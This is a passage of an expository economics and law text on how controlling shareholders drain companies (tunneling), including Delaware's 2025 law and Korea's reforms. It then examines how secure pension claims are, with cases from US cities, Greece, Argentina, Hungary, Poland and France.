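The controlling owner receives a share α of the dividends, plus what he diverts, minus the cost of diverting it. If he diverts one more pound, he gains the pound but loses α of it in dividends, which leaves him 1 − α before costs. He therefore keeps diverting money until the cost of diverting the next pound equals 1 − α. For the family with 26% of B, that is 74p. A sole owner has no reason to divert anything, because he would lose a pound in dividends for every pound he took.

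In this model, better law makes each additional pound more expensive to divert. The owner can transfer money to himself almost directly where judges tolerate something close to theft, but under strict law he wastes much of it on disguising what he is doing.

In a special case, the economists set the cost at ½ks², so that the owner diverts (1 − α)/k of the profits. Suppose B earns £100 million and k is 4, an invented figure. The family diverts £18.5 million and wastes £6.8 million of it. Doubling k halves the diversion to £9.25 million. Raising the family's stake from 26% to 50% with the law unchanged would reduce it only to £12.5 million.

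Investors who expect the family to divert 18.5% of B's profits will pay less for B's shares. The founder who sold the shares then bears the cost, and someone who buys at the low price may get a good return. Shareholders who paid full price before the family started diverting profits lose the most.

La Porta and his co-authors tested the model on 539 large firms with a controlling owner in 27 wealthy countries, using data mostly from 1995 and 1996. They compared each firm's market value with the value of its assets in its accounts. For every £100 of assets, investors valued firms about £28 more in countries with English-style common law, where shareholders were expected to have better protection. A rise in the controlling owner's stake from 20% to 30% added at most about £5.

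The test measures share prices, so it is only indirect evidence of tunneling. The United States also had by far the highest valuations in the sample, and American firms may have been worth more for other reasons. The economists also scored each country on six shareholder rights. Holger Spamann rechecked those scores in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010) and corrected them for 33 of 46 countries. With his corrections, common-law countries no longer had clearly better protection.

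### Warehouses, loans, invoices and squeeze-outs

A controlling owner can drain a company by buying its property for too little or selling it his own for too much. The usual remedy is to make him disclose the deal and seek approval from people who don't stand to gain from it, either directors without ties to him or a majority of the other shareholders. But he usually has enough votes to choose all the directors, including the supposedly independent ones. And a retiree with 200 shares has little reason to read a 150-page document before voting, so a shareholder vote protects her mainly if a pension fund with a large stake reads it.

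The company may instead lend the controlling owner money, at low interest or with little prospect of repayment. Identifying a loan doesn't require valuing an asset, so lawmakers can simply ban such loans. In 2002 the US Congress banned most personal loans from listed companies to their directors and executives.

Overpriced supplies are harder to catch. If B buys its packaging from a firm that the family owns outright and pays 5% too much, no single invoice is large enough to require a shareholder vote. Shareholders depend on auditors, annual disclosure of such dealings and, if they sue, a judge willing to decide whether the price was fair.

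Some judges are reluctant to intervene when a controlling owner does business with the company. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) describes a French case in which the Peronnet family built a warehouse through a firm it owned and rented the building to another company it controlled. That company's other shareholders complained that it could have built the warehouse itself and that the rent was too high. The court sided with the family because the arrangement had a plausible business purpose.

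An owner with enough votes can also force the other shareholders to sell him their shares, usually through a merger. Lawyers call this a squeeze-out. If he pays £8 for shares worth £12, a shareholder may be able to ask a judge to set the price, in a process called appraisal. But she may have to wait years and pay for experts, and the judge could decide the shares were worth only £7.

The dentist won't spend £1 million on a lawsuit to recover £500. In an American class action, one shareholder can sue on behalf of the others. If 20,000 people have each lost £500, the claim is worth £10 million, and a lawyer may take the case for a quarter of whatever he recovers. But lawyers also bring weak cases, which companies settle because a trial would cost more.

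### How much do controlling owners take?

Owners who tunnel rarely record it as such, so economists have had to look for indirect evidence. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Marianne Bertrand, Paras Mehta and Sendhil Mullainathan studied Indian business groups by calculating how much extra profit a firm should earn when its whole industry has a good year. Independent firms' profits rose by roughly the predicted amount, but those of group firms rose by about 30% less.

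The economists found that when a firm in which the family had a small stake did well, profits rose at firms in the same group where the family had a large stake. They found no similar flow the other way, which one would expect to see if the firms were insuring each other, with lucky ones helping unlucky ones. Much of the difference was in items outside the firms' ordinary business, where one would expect to find cheap loans and odd asset sales.

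Jordan Siegel and Prithwiraj Choudhury re-examined the Indian data in 2012 and objected that group firms compete differently from independent ones, so a good year for the industry may affect them differently even if nobody steals. This is a serious problem for the 30% figure, but it is less clear why a different business strategy would make profits appear at the firms where the family's stake is largest.

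Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales studied what buyers pay for control in *Private Benefits of Control* (2004). Suppose a company's shares trade at £10 and someone pays £15 a share for a controlling 40% block. The buyer must expect to get something from the block that other shareholders won't get. The extra £5 a share, paid on 40% of the shares, comes to 20% of the company's market value.

In 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000, the average premium was 14%. Country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil, and were about 1% in Britain and the United States. Some of the premium may reflect the prestige of owning a newspaper or a football club rather than expected theft, but prestige would hardly explain a 65% average across Brazilian companies.

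Dyck and Zingales also compared the countries' institutions. Several legal protections were associated with low premiums, but when the two considered all the factors together, newspaper readership and tax enforcement mattered most. A tax inspector who finds that B overpaid the family's packaging firm is trying to collect tax on B's hidden profits, but his work also protects the dentist.

### From rules on paper to repayment

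*The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2008), by Simeon Djankov and three co-authors, compared countries' rules by asking law firms in 72 countries about an imaginary Mr James, who owns 60% of one company and 90% of another. He makes the first company buy unused trucks from the second at too high a price. If the first company overpays by £10 million, he loses £6 million through his stake in it and gains £9 million through his stake in the second.

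Lawyers in different countries were surveyed about the rules in force in 2003 for a deal between a company and its controlling owner. They said who would have to approve the deal, what the owner would have to disclose, and how easily the other shareholders could sue and prove their case. In countries with stricter rules, stock markets were larger relative to the economy and buyers paid smaller premiums for controlling stakes. Fines and prison terms made no clear difference. The lawyers' answers may not show how often judges applied the rules.

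In China, rules alone did little to stop this for years. Guohua Jiang, Charles Lee and Heng Yue showed in *Tunneling through Intercorporate Loans* (2010) that controlling owners borrowed billions of yuan from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. The loans appeared in the published accounts under "other receivables", and many were never repaid. Companies with the largest balances later performed worse than others. Auditors often objected, and the securities regulator issued several warnings. But the regulator had little power over the controlling owners, many of which were state-owned groups.

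In 2006 the government then made draining a listed company a crime, set a year-end deadline, and had eight government bodies threaten controlling owners and their managers with personal punishment. The loan balances fell sharply. Another reform at about that time probably helped too, because it let controlling owners sell shares they previously couldn't trade, which gave them more to gain from a high share price. But the managers of a state-owned group also knew that the same government could end their careers.

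Russia also had good rules on paper. Its 1995 company law required the other shareholders or disinterested directors to approve large deals that involved a conflict of interest, because the drafters expected little from the courts. Two of the drafters, Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman, described what happened next in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), written with Anna Tarassova.

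In 1999 the oil company Yukos wanted its partly owned subsidiaries to sell it oil for less than $2 a barrel, when the world price was about $15. It also planned new share issues that would dilute the minority shareholders' stakes. The minority had enough votes to block the plans, but according to Black and his co-authors, a compliant judge ruled just before the shareholder meetings that they couldn't vote. The drafters had tried to write rules that would work without good courts, but the rules still needed courts that didn't actively help the controlling owner.

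### Did investors trust companies before the law protected them?

La Porta and his co-authors hold that good law comes before large stock markets, because investors pay more for shares when the law protects them, and founders then sell more shares. Julian Franks, Colin Mayer and Stefano Rossi used British history to challenge this view in *Ownership: Evolution and Regulation* (2009).

British shareholders had few legal protections before 1948. Under *Foss v Harbottle* (1843), the company itself normally had to sue anyone who wronged it, which did little good if the wrongdoers controlled the company. Yet Franks and his co-authors found that ownership spread about as fast in firms founded around 1900 as in firms founded around 1960. The founding families' stakes shrank mainly because firms issued shares to buy other firms. Bidders commonly offered all shareholders the same price, although no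 law required it.

The explanation may be that these firms expected to need investors again. Suppose the family that controls B also plans to sell shares in another firm that it owns outright for £200 million. If investors remember the warehouse and offer 20% less, the family loses £40 million, more than the £29.6 million it made on the warehouse. Many early British shareholders also lived near the firms they invested in and traded on local stock exchanges, so news of bad behaviour would have reached them quickly.

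Even before 1948, however, British courts enforced contracts and punished plain fraud, and an Act of 1900 required companies to disclose certain facts when they sold shares to the public. Reputation may have worked partly because investors could believe what companies told them.

A good reputation is also worth less when business is bad. *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis* (2000), by Simon Johnson, Peter Boone, Alasdair Breach and Eric Friedman, covers 25 emerging markets. Stock markets and currencies fell further in 1997 and 1998 where investors had weaker legal protection. The economists argued that this happened because controlling owners steal more when they expect low returns on new investment, since they then have less reason to please investors.

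Controlling owners can quickly change their minds about draining a company, as those of Yukos did after 1999, when they decided that a high share price would serve them better. They published accounts to international standards, appointed foreign directors and paid dividends, though Russian courts had hardly improved. Helped by rising oil prices, the company's market value rose from under $1 billion to more than $20 billion by 2003, but shareholders who had sold in 1999 got none of that gain. The Russian government later broke the company up over tax claims.

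The British evidence suggests that stock markets can grow without strong law. But reputation won't restrain a family that has already raised all the capital it needs, so the law has to stop that family from draining the company.

### Delaware's 2025 law

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its corporate law applies to them wherever they do business. Until 2025, a controlling owner could avoid a court's scrutiny of a deal with his own company only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. If only one of those groups approved, a judge could still examine whether the deal was fair, but the shareholders had to prove that it was unfair. If neither approved, the controlling owner had to prove that it was fair.

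In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule strictly to the internet company IAC, which controlled Match Group, the owner of several dating apps. Minority shareholders complained that IAC had benefited at their expense when the two companies separated. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, IAC had sought both approvals, and a lower court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court revived it because one member of the three-person committee had close ties to IAC.

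Some companies were thinking of leaving Delaware because of recent rulings when the state changed its law on 25 March 2025. Many people saw the change as an effort to win those companies back, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

Under Delaware's amended *General Corporation Law*, either approval is enough for most deals with a controlling owner. He still needs both to take the company private, which usually means squeezing out the other shareholders. If he gets neither, he can still defend the deal as fair. The family in the pyramid could therefore buy B's warehouse with the consent of a committee of two directors, without asking the other shareholders. The committee must know the material facts, have the power to refuse, and act in good faith and without gross negligence.

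The law also makes it harder to challenge the directors on the committee. If a listed company's board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's test of independence from the company and the controlling owner, a court must presume that he has no conflict unless shareholders rebut this with "substantial and particularized facts". The controlling owner's choice of a director doesn't by itself count against that director. Someone with less than a third of the votes doesn't count as a controlling owner unless he has the right to choose most of the board.

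The change soon affected shareholders of Clearway Energy, which had bought an asset from its majority shareholder in April 2024. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), a committee that the board considered independent approved the purchase, but the shareholders never voted on it. A shareholder sued in May 2025, claiming that Clearway had paid too much. Under the old rule, a judge would have had to examine the price.

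He argued that the new law violated the state's constitution because it took power from the state's judges and applied to deals made before it passed. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It held that judges could still hear such cases and that the legislature had only changed the standard for deciding them. The court didn't decide whether Clearway had overpaid.

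Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) welcomes the law for making the rules predictable again. Faruqi & Faruqi's *DExit Averted* (2026), from a firm that often represents shareholders who sue, argues that it shifts power from shareholders to boards and controlling owners. Both descriptions can be true. A committee that bargains hard may get B's shareholders a better price than a vote would, since a vote only lets them accept or refuse the family's offer. But the family's votes elected the directors on that committee, and a judge now has less chance to examine whether they actually bargained.

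### Directors' duties in South Korea

South Korea moved in the opposite direction in the same year. Families control its largest companies through chains of shareholdings, and investors have long valued Korean shares below similar ones abroad. According to Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), directors owed a duty of loyalty to the company, which courts often read as excluding any direct duty to shareholders.

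A merger can harm a company's shareholders without harming the company. In 2015 two Samsung companies, Cheil Industries and Samsung C&T, merged on terms that valued one Cheil share at about three C&T shares. Samsung's founding family owned about 42% of Cheil and 1.4% of C&T, so it gained from a high price for Cheil. If that price was too high, C&T's shareholders lost money to Cheil's, but neither company lost anything.

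The other shareholders could vote on the merger, but the largest of them, the state pension fund, supported it. Courts later convicted a former health minister of pressing the fund to do so. They acquitted the family's heir, Lee Jae-yong, of wrongdoing over the merger, in a ruling that became final in July 2025.

In March 2025 parliament passed a bill to widen directors' duties, but the acting president vetoed it on 1 April (Invest Korea, 2025). Lee Jae-myung, who had promised the change in his campaign, became president in June, and parliament passed a new bill on 3 July (Yulchon, *Impact of the Recent Amendments to the Korean Commercial Code*, 2025). Directors now owe loyalty to shareholders as well as the company, and must protect shareholders as a whole and treat them equitably. Kim, Ku and Kim (2025), three Korean lawyers, expect this to help shareholders who suffer a direct loss that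 the company doesn't share, as C&T's may have done. They think suing over an underpriced warehouse will remain hard, since shareholders there lose only because the company does.

Later amendments gave minority shareholders a better chance of electing directors. Large listed companies must now allow cumulative voting, in which a shareholder gets one vote per share for each vacant seat and can give all of them to one candidate. Anyone with just over 10% of the votes can be sure of winning a seat if shareholders fill nine at once, but it takes just over 25% if they fill only three.

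Some companies responded by shrinking their boards or changing directors' terms, according to The Korea Times' *Korea tightens corporate governance disclosure rules to strengthen shareholder protections* (2026). In November 2026 regulators told companies to explain such changes and say whether they weakened cumulative voting, but didn't ban the changes.

Since March 2026 Korean companies must also cancel shares they buy back, usually within a year. Families had used these shares to strengthen their control. Suppose a family owned 25% of a company that held 15% of its own shares. The company couldn't vote those shares, but if it split in two, it could receive 15% of the new subsidiary, with votes. Together with its own 25%, the family would then control 40% of the subsidiary's votes without spending anything. Samsung Electronics planned to cancel shares worth about 16 trillion won ($10.2 billion),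 according to The Korea Herald's *End of treasury stock*. Business groups complain that Korean firms have lost a defence against hostile takeovers and lack the alternatives that American firms use.

Incumbents can use protective rules for their own benefit. Korea Zinc's management wanted to stop a large shareholder, Young Poong, from voting at the March 2025 annual meeting. A Korea Zinc subsidiary bought more than 10% of Young Poong, which triggered a rule against voting when companies own each other's shares. In November 2026 a Seoul court ruled that management had used company assets for its own benefit and annulled the election of five directors, according to The Korea Times' *Court rules Korea Zinc management misused company assets to block MBK-Young Poong* (2026). Young Poong and its ally were Korea Zinc's largest shareholder and could afford the lawsuit, but the ruling still came 20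 months after the meeting.

It is too early to tell whether the reforms have reduced tunneling. Korean shares rose nearly 50% in early 2026, but a boom in computer chips was one of the main reasons. They traded at 1.74 times the book value of companies' net assets, compared with 2.03 in Japan and 5.55 in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *Korea needs stronger shareholder powers, Kosdaq chair says* (2026). Korean companies still need to give only two weeks' notice of a shareholder meeting.

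Amar Gill, who heads an association of institutional investors in Asia, wants Korea to go further and make anyone who buys control of a company offer to buy all the other shares at the highest price they paid (The Korea Times, *Korea emerges as regional leader in corporate governance reform*, 2026). If someone paid £15 a share for a controlling block when the market price was £10, the dentist could sell them her shares for £15 too. But having to offer that price for every share might deter some buyers, including some who would run the company better.

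### Who has a reason to protect small shareholders?

American lawyers protect small shareholders because they are paid a portion of what they recover, and judges set that portion. In a case over Tesla directors' pay, summarised by Justia, the directors agreed to return cash, shares and share options, and the lawyers asked for a percentage of their total value. The Delaware Supreme Court cut the lawyers' fee because the options were worth less to the company than the lawyers claimed. Lower fees save shareholders money but make the next lawsuit less attractive to lawyers.

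Delaware gets roughly a quarter of its general revenue from taxes and fees on companies, so its legislators have a reason to please the people who choose where to incorporate, usually founders or boards. Small shareholders influence that choice only indirectly, because a founder who incorporates where the law protects them weakly may get less for his shares.

Korean politicians backed corporate governance reforms to win votes. Investors had wanted the reforms for nearly two decades. In CNA's *South Korea Justice Minister reassures investors on corporate governance reform* (2026), the justice minister said they faced "enormous opposition from the business community". The reforms passed after the number of individual Koreans who own shares had more than doubled, from about 6 million in 2019 to about 14 million.

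## Why are pensions paid, and when have they been cut?

A shareholder's claim is backed by the company's assets, such as factories and bank accounts, but many retirees' largest claim is a pension with no such assets behind it. A 75-year-old Frenchman's pension comes mostly from current workers' wages, and if they stopped paying, he would have no asset to sell.

### What a retiree legally owns

In a funded pension, a manager invests contributions while people work and later pays their pensions from the investments. An American with an individual account at work owns what is in it. A trustee holds the money, so the employer's creditors can't take it, but nobody makes up the loss if share prices fall.

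Other employers promise a fixed pension for life, usually based on salary and years of service. The retiree owns this promise, but the fund behind it may be too small to pay the full pension. When the carmaker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, in 1963, its pension fund covered only part of what it owed. Existing retirees and workers over 60 got their full pensions. More than 4,000 workers aged 40 to 59 got about 15% of the value of theirs, and most younger workers got nothing. In 1974 Congress made private employers set more money aside and created an insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which pays the pensions of failed plans up to a limit.

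Economists call a pension like the Frenchman's pay-as-you-go. American Social Security works mostly this way, and its retirees own less than many of them think. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes from 1936 to 1955 and then drew $55.60 a month, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It stopped his pension under a law Congress had passed in 1954, after he had paid nearly all his contributions.

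Nestor argued that he had built up a property right. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, by five votes to four according to the legal archive Oyez. The majority held that his interest was not contractual, unlike that of someone who pays premiums for an annuity (a policy that provides an income for life). It said a property right would deprive the system of "flexibility and boldness in adjustment to ever-changing conditions". Congress still can't cut people off for no rational reason, but it can reduce everyone's pension by ordinary law without owing them compensation.

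Public employees in Illinois have a much stronger claim. The state's 1970 constitution, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Illinois Pension Reform*, makes membership of a public pension scheme "an enforceable contractual relationship" whose benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired". In 2013 legislators passed a law to reduce the pensions of people who had joined four of the state's five schemes before 2011, mainly by shrinking the annual increases. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015).

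The state had argued that its general power to protect the public let it cut pensions in an emergency, but the court rejected this, the law firm Franczek Radelet reports. Skeel (2015), a law professor, was surprised that the ruling seemed to bar Illinois from ever reducing the pensions of current or retired employees, however bad its finances became. A year earlier, in *Kanerva v. Weems* (2014), the Illinois Supreme Court had held that the clause also covered the state's contribution to retirees' health insurance.

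A legal right to a pension doesn't ensure that the fund has enough money to pay it, though. The Illinois schemes held well under half of what they needed, and the state's courts had earlier refused to read the constitution's pension clause as requiring any particular level of funding. Legislators had also reduced pensions for anyone who joined from 2011 onwards, which they could do safely because most of those people had not yet been hired at the time of the vote.

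### Why workers pay

Economists often explain pay-as-you-go pensions with an overlapping-generations model. Paul Samuelson published the best-known early version in 1958. In a simple version, people work in the first half of adult life and are retired in the second half. Each generation of workers supports the retired generation because it expects the next generation to support it.

Suppose a worker pays £100,000 into the system over her career. Total contributions grow by g from one generation to the next, so if her successors pay, she gets £100,000 × (1 + g). The chance that they pay is p. If she had saved privately instead, she would have earned a return of r. On average, supporting the system beats saving only if

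p(1 + g) > 1 + r

If g is 60% and r is 40%, she gets £160,000 if her successors pay and £140,000 from saving. The pension has the higher expected value only if p, the probability that they pay, exceeds 1.4/1.6, or 0.875, so a one in eight chance that the next generation refuses removes its advantage.

Contributions can grow because there are more workers or because each of them earns more. A workforce that grows by 25% and wages that grow by 28% together make g 60%. If the workforce stops growing and wages still rise by 28%, she gets £128,000 from the system, less than she would have had from saving, even if her successors are certain to pay. Countries where people have fewer children face roughly this problem. Private returns can also be much higher than 40%. At 3% a year above inflation, £100,000 grows to about £243,000 in 30 years.

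She could lose her private savings too. If she keeps them with probability q, the right-hand side becomes q(1 + r). With q at 0.9, p only has to exceed about 0.79. Someone who expects the government to seize private savings therefore has more reason to rely on the next generation.

The expectation of a pension gives workers a reason to support retirees only if the next generation will support those who paid for their own elders and abandon those who didn't. If the next generation would support them anyway, workers would do best to pay nothing. If everyone knew which generation of workers would be the last, that generation would have no reason to contribute, because it would have no successors to pay its pensions. The generation before it would foresee this and refuse too, and so on back to the present.

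A payer who will never be old has no such motive. A man with an illness that will kill him at 50 loses every pound he contributes, unless his widow or children can claim something. When r is higher than g, healthy workers lack this motive too. Yet workers in slow-growing, ageing countries still pay, so something else must keep the system going there.

Workers pay for pensions partly out of affection. Many would otherwise have to support their own mothers, and a public pension spreads that cost across families. Past contributions matter too. Suppose everyone pays £5,000 a year from age 25 to 65 and then collects £10,000 a year until 85. A 25-year-old will pay £200,000 and get £200,000 back, which is a bad investment. But a 45-year-old has already paid half, and can't get it back if the system closes. She has £100,000 left to pay for the same £200,000, a return of about 3.5% a year, so she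 has good reason to keep the system going, and people over 45 have even more reason.

The first retirees do best. Ida May Fuller, who in 1940 received the first monthly Social Security payment, had paid less than $25 in taxes and collected about $22,900 before she died at 100.

Politicians can offer a similar gift by spending a fund that was supposed to build up. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)*, found that at least 166 countries had public pensions but that no such programme had stayed fully funded for long. Chile, Germany and Sweden had systems that were meant to be funded, but politicians soon made them unfunded. The American system created in 1935 was supposed to be partly funded, but Congress changed the plan in 1939, before the first monthly pensions were paid.

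### Do the votes of the old protect them?

Old people vote more than young people. In the 2020 American presidential election, about 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 reported voting, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011 British governments have usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. They kept to this from 2016 to 2020, while they froze most working-age benefits.

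Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003), in *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, argue that retirees' numbers only partly explain why pensions are paid. A working plumber cares about pensions but also about building rules, wages and schools. A retired plumber has fewer other interests, so a politician can more easily win his vote with a pension.

The same economists offer another explanation in *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, in which groups exert political pressure by spending time rather than money. Retired people lose less in wages when they spend an hour at a protest. The economists add that nearly everyone expects to become old, while few people expect to change their sex or race, so the old face less opposition than other groups that want help. Surveys of political participation in several countries supported their prediction that the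 old would be more single-minded.

Pensions may create some of retirees' political power. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that older Americans became much more politically active as Social Security grew, especially those with low incomes, who depended on it most. If she is right, Social Security is part of the reason older Americans now vote at high rates, and their voting helps protect the programme.

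A more serious objection is that pensions also grew under governments that didn't need votes. In *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin compared countries over time and looked closely at South America and southern Europe. They found that democracy had little effect on pension spending after allowing for a country's economy and population. If anything, democracies spent slightly less. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin also reported in a 1999 paper that a country's age structure explained little of its spending per old person, which counts against the idea that more old voters win bigger pensions.

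These comparisons are good evidence that elections aren't necessary for generous pensions. They are weaker evidence about whether a particular retiree's pension is safe, because a dictatorship can spend as much as a democracy and still choose whom to pay. Chile's military government moved new workers into private accounts in 1981, but let the armed forces and police keep their state pensions.

### Three American cities

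Prichard, a poor city of about 23,000 people in Alabama, learned in 2004 that its pension fund would run out in 2009. The fund ran out that year, and in September the city stopped paying pensions to about 150 retired employees, although state law required it to pay them in full. Some retirees went back to work or filed for bankruptcy, and a later settlement restored only part of the money. The city went on paying the police officers and clerks who still worked for it. Unlike the retirees, these workers could have stopped working if the city hadn't paid them.

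Central Falls, a Rhode Island city of 19,000, filed for bankruptcy in August 2011 and cut the pensions of retired police officers and firefighters by up to 55%. Bondholders got everything they were owed. Weeks before the filing, state legislators had given bondholders first claim on the tax revenue of any Rhode Island city, because they feared lenders would otherwise charge every city and town in the state higher interest. The state then added enough money to keep the retirees at 75% of their old pensions, at first for five years.

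Detroit did almost the reverse. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with about $18 billion of debts. Michigan's constitution protects public pensions in much the same way as Illinois's, but a federal judge, Steven Rhodes, ruled that federal bankruptcy law overrode it. (An American state can't go bankrupt, so Illinois's own pension schemes don't face this danger.)

Most retired city workers in Detroit lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future inflation increases. Some also had to give back interest that the city had credited to their savings accounts. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions and roughly half of the increases. They had no Social Security to fall back on, and their fund was in better shape. Both groups lost most of their health insurance, for which the city paid about a tenth of what it owed.

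Some of the city's lenders got 74 cents on the dollar and others got about 14 cents, so they complained that the pensioners were getting special treatment. Creditors also wanted the city to sell its paintings, which included works by Van Gogh and Matisse. Charitable foundations, the state and the museum's donors offered about $816 million over 20 years if the money went to pensions and the paintings stayed. Without the offer, ordinary city retirees would have faced cuts of up to 27%. The retirees voted for the plan, which treated them well partly because the city owned art that donors wanted to keep there.

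### Greece

In 2010, the Greek government could no longer afford to borrow at market interest rates. Other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund lent it money on condition that it cut spending. Pensions were one of its largest expenses, and the government cut them about a dozen times in the following years.

Greek pensioners used to receive 14 payments a year, with a double payment at Christmas and smaller bonuses at Easter and in the summer. The government shrank the extra payments in 2010 and abolished them from 2013. The yearly income of someone on €700 a month therefore fell from €9,800 to €8,400, a loss of 14%, even if the monthly amount stayed the same. The government also cut larger monthly pensions, and some of the people receiving them lost more than 40% in all.

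The Greek government spared small pensions because their owners had little else to live on, and cut large ones because that saved more money. In 2012, private investors lost over half the face value of their Greek bonds. The European Central Bank and the official lenders did not take this loss, because Greece needed them for its next loan. Greek pension funds also held government bonds, and lost more than €10 billion.

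Greek pensioners could vote in Greece but not in the countries lending it money. In January 2015 they helped elect a party that promised to reverse some of the pension cuts. By August the government it led had signed a new loan agreement that required more cuts.

Greek courts reversed some of the cuts, but slowly. In 2015 the country's highest administrative court declared the cuts of 2012 unconstitutional, partly because the government had not studied how they would affect pensioners' lives. Five years later the court ordered the state to repay only 11 months of the cuts, and the state paid about €1.4 billion. The government also cancelled another round of cuts due in 2019, after its finances had improved and the lenders agreed.

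### Governments that took over private accounts

In October 2008 Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, proposed closing the country's private pension funds, and Congress agreed within a month. The state took over investments worth between $25 billion and $30 billion from more than nine million people and promised them state pensions in return. Retirees who had already bought annuities from insurance companies kept them.

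The government said it wanted to protect people from falling markets, and the funds had lost a lot that year. But it also had large debts to pay in 2009, and few investors would lend to it after its 2001 default. More than half of the funds' money was already in government bonds, so the state took back its own debt along with the savings.

In theory, Hungary's government let people choose whether to keep their private pensions. About three million Hungarians had private pension accounts, worth some 10% of GDP. Late in 2010 the government announced that the accounts would go to the state unless their owners applied by the end of January 2011 to keep them. Anyone who kept their account would stop earning a state pension, even though their employer would still contribute to the state system. About 97% gave up their accounts. They received in cash any return they had earned above inflation, and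 the state used most of the rest to pay debts and current expenses. In November 2010, before the transfer, parliament had stripped the constitutional court of most of its power to review budget and tax laws.

In February 2014 Poland took about half of the assets in its private pension funds, mostly government bonds, worth 153 billion zlotys (about $50 billion). The state cancelled the bonds and credited savers with future state pensions. The funds kept their shares, which avoided a huge forced sale on the Warsaw stock exchange. The government also stopped sending new contributions to the funds unless a worker asked it to, and only about 15% did. In 2015 the constitutional court upheld most of the changes, partly because it regarded contributions to the funds as public money.

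The Poles may not have lost anything on the day of the transfer. If the state replaced a woman's 40,000 zlotys in government bonds with a state pension credit of 40,000 zlotys, it owed her the same amount before and after. But the pension credit was easier to cut, because defaulting on a bond frightens everyone who might lend to the government, while changing a pension formula mainly upsets pensioners.

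The transfers also made the governments look less indebted. European Union rules count bonds as public debt but leave out promised pensions. Poland's official debt fell by about 9% of GDP, although the government still owed the pensions.

### Rescuing the truck drivers

American truck drivers, miners and bakers often have pensions from plans that many employers share and a union helps to run. Some of these plans were running out of money by the 2010s, because firms had closed and fewer workers were paying in for each retiree. If a plan ran out, its insurer would pay a retiree with 30 years of service at most $12,870 a year. The insurance fund for these plans was also on course to run out of money in 2026.

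In 2014 Congress let the weakest plans reduce pensions that people were already receiving. Central States, a truck drivers' plan with more than 350,000 members, applied to make large cuts. The Treasury refused in 2016 because the cuts wouldn't have saved the plan.

In March 2021 Congress voted to give failing plans enough money to pay full pensions for about 30 years. The plans don't have to repay it, and those that had already cut pensions had to restore them. Congress's budget office expected this to cost about $86 billion. The Central States plan got $35.8 billion. Without that money, its members would have lost around 60% of their pensions.

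Most taxpayers who bore the cost will never draw a pension from these plans, so the generational bargain can't explain the rescue. It passed with only Democratic votes, as part of a much larger pandemic spending package. Many of the retirees lived in Ohio, Michigan and other states where both parties were competing for union members' votes. Prichard's 150 pensioners had no comparable influence in Congress.

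### Social Security's shrinking reserve

The American retirement fund has spent more than it collected since 2021 and covers the difference from its reserve, which stood at $2.3 trillion at the end of 2025. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) projects that the reserve will run out in the last quarter of 2032. Incoming revenue would then cover 78% of scheduled pensions, falling to 62% by 2100. At 78%, a retiree due $2,000 a month would get $1,560. Congress could let the retirement fund use the disability fund's money, which would delay the shortfall until the third quarter of 2034.

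The trustees' forecast for the two funds together got worse in 2026, for reasons that partly fit the generational model. They now expect American women to have 1.75 children each in the long run, down from 1.90, and fewer immigrants to arrive, so fewer workers will contribute. A 2025 law also lowered the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits. Today's retirees keep a little more money, but the reserve will run out sooner because part of that tax goes to the fund.

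Congress faced a similar shortage in 1983. It delayed that year's increase for inflation by six months and began to tax the benefits of better-off retirees. But it put much of the burden on people 45 or younger by slowly raising the age for a full pension from 65 to as much as 67. A 45-year-old had 20 years to prepare and was less likely than a pensioner to vote based on the issue.

### France's suspended reform

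In 2023, France's government raised the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64, forcing the reform through parliament without a vote despite months of protests. The increase was gradual and affected people who were still working, so existing pensioners lost nothing.

Two years later Sébastien Lecornu, a prime minister without a majority, needed the Socialists' support to stay in office. In October 2025 he offered to suspend the reform until after the 2027 presidential election (TRT World, *French PM backs delaying pension reform until 2027 amid political turmoil*). In December the National Assembly passed the budget containing the suspension by 247 votes to 234. According to Senioractu's *Retraite* (2025), the suspension froze the minimum age at 62 years and nine months until January 2028, and the government expected 3.5 million people to benefit.

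Malakoff Humanis' *Suspension de la réforme des retraites* put the cost of suspending the pension reform at €100 million in 2026 and €1.4 billion in 2027 under the government's first draft. Part of the money was to come from smaller increases for current pensioners, so the plan would have helped people close to retirement at the expense of those already retired.

Current pensions have also been hard to cut. In its budget for 2027, the government proposed to guarantee increases in line with inflation only for the smallest pensions. On 18 November 2026 the Senate, where the right and centre have a majority, rejected this and voted to end the suspension, according to Entrevue's *Budget de la Sécurité sociale 2027* (2026). It hoped to recover some of the money by abolishing a 10% tax allowance for retirees. Journal du Net's *Les Républicains au Sénat demandent de revoir plusieurs mesures d'économies*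 (2026) reports that within about a week the Senate's largest group on the right had dropped that plan too.

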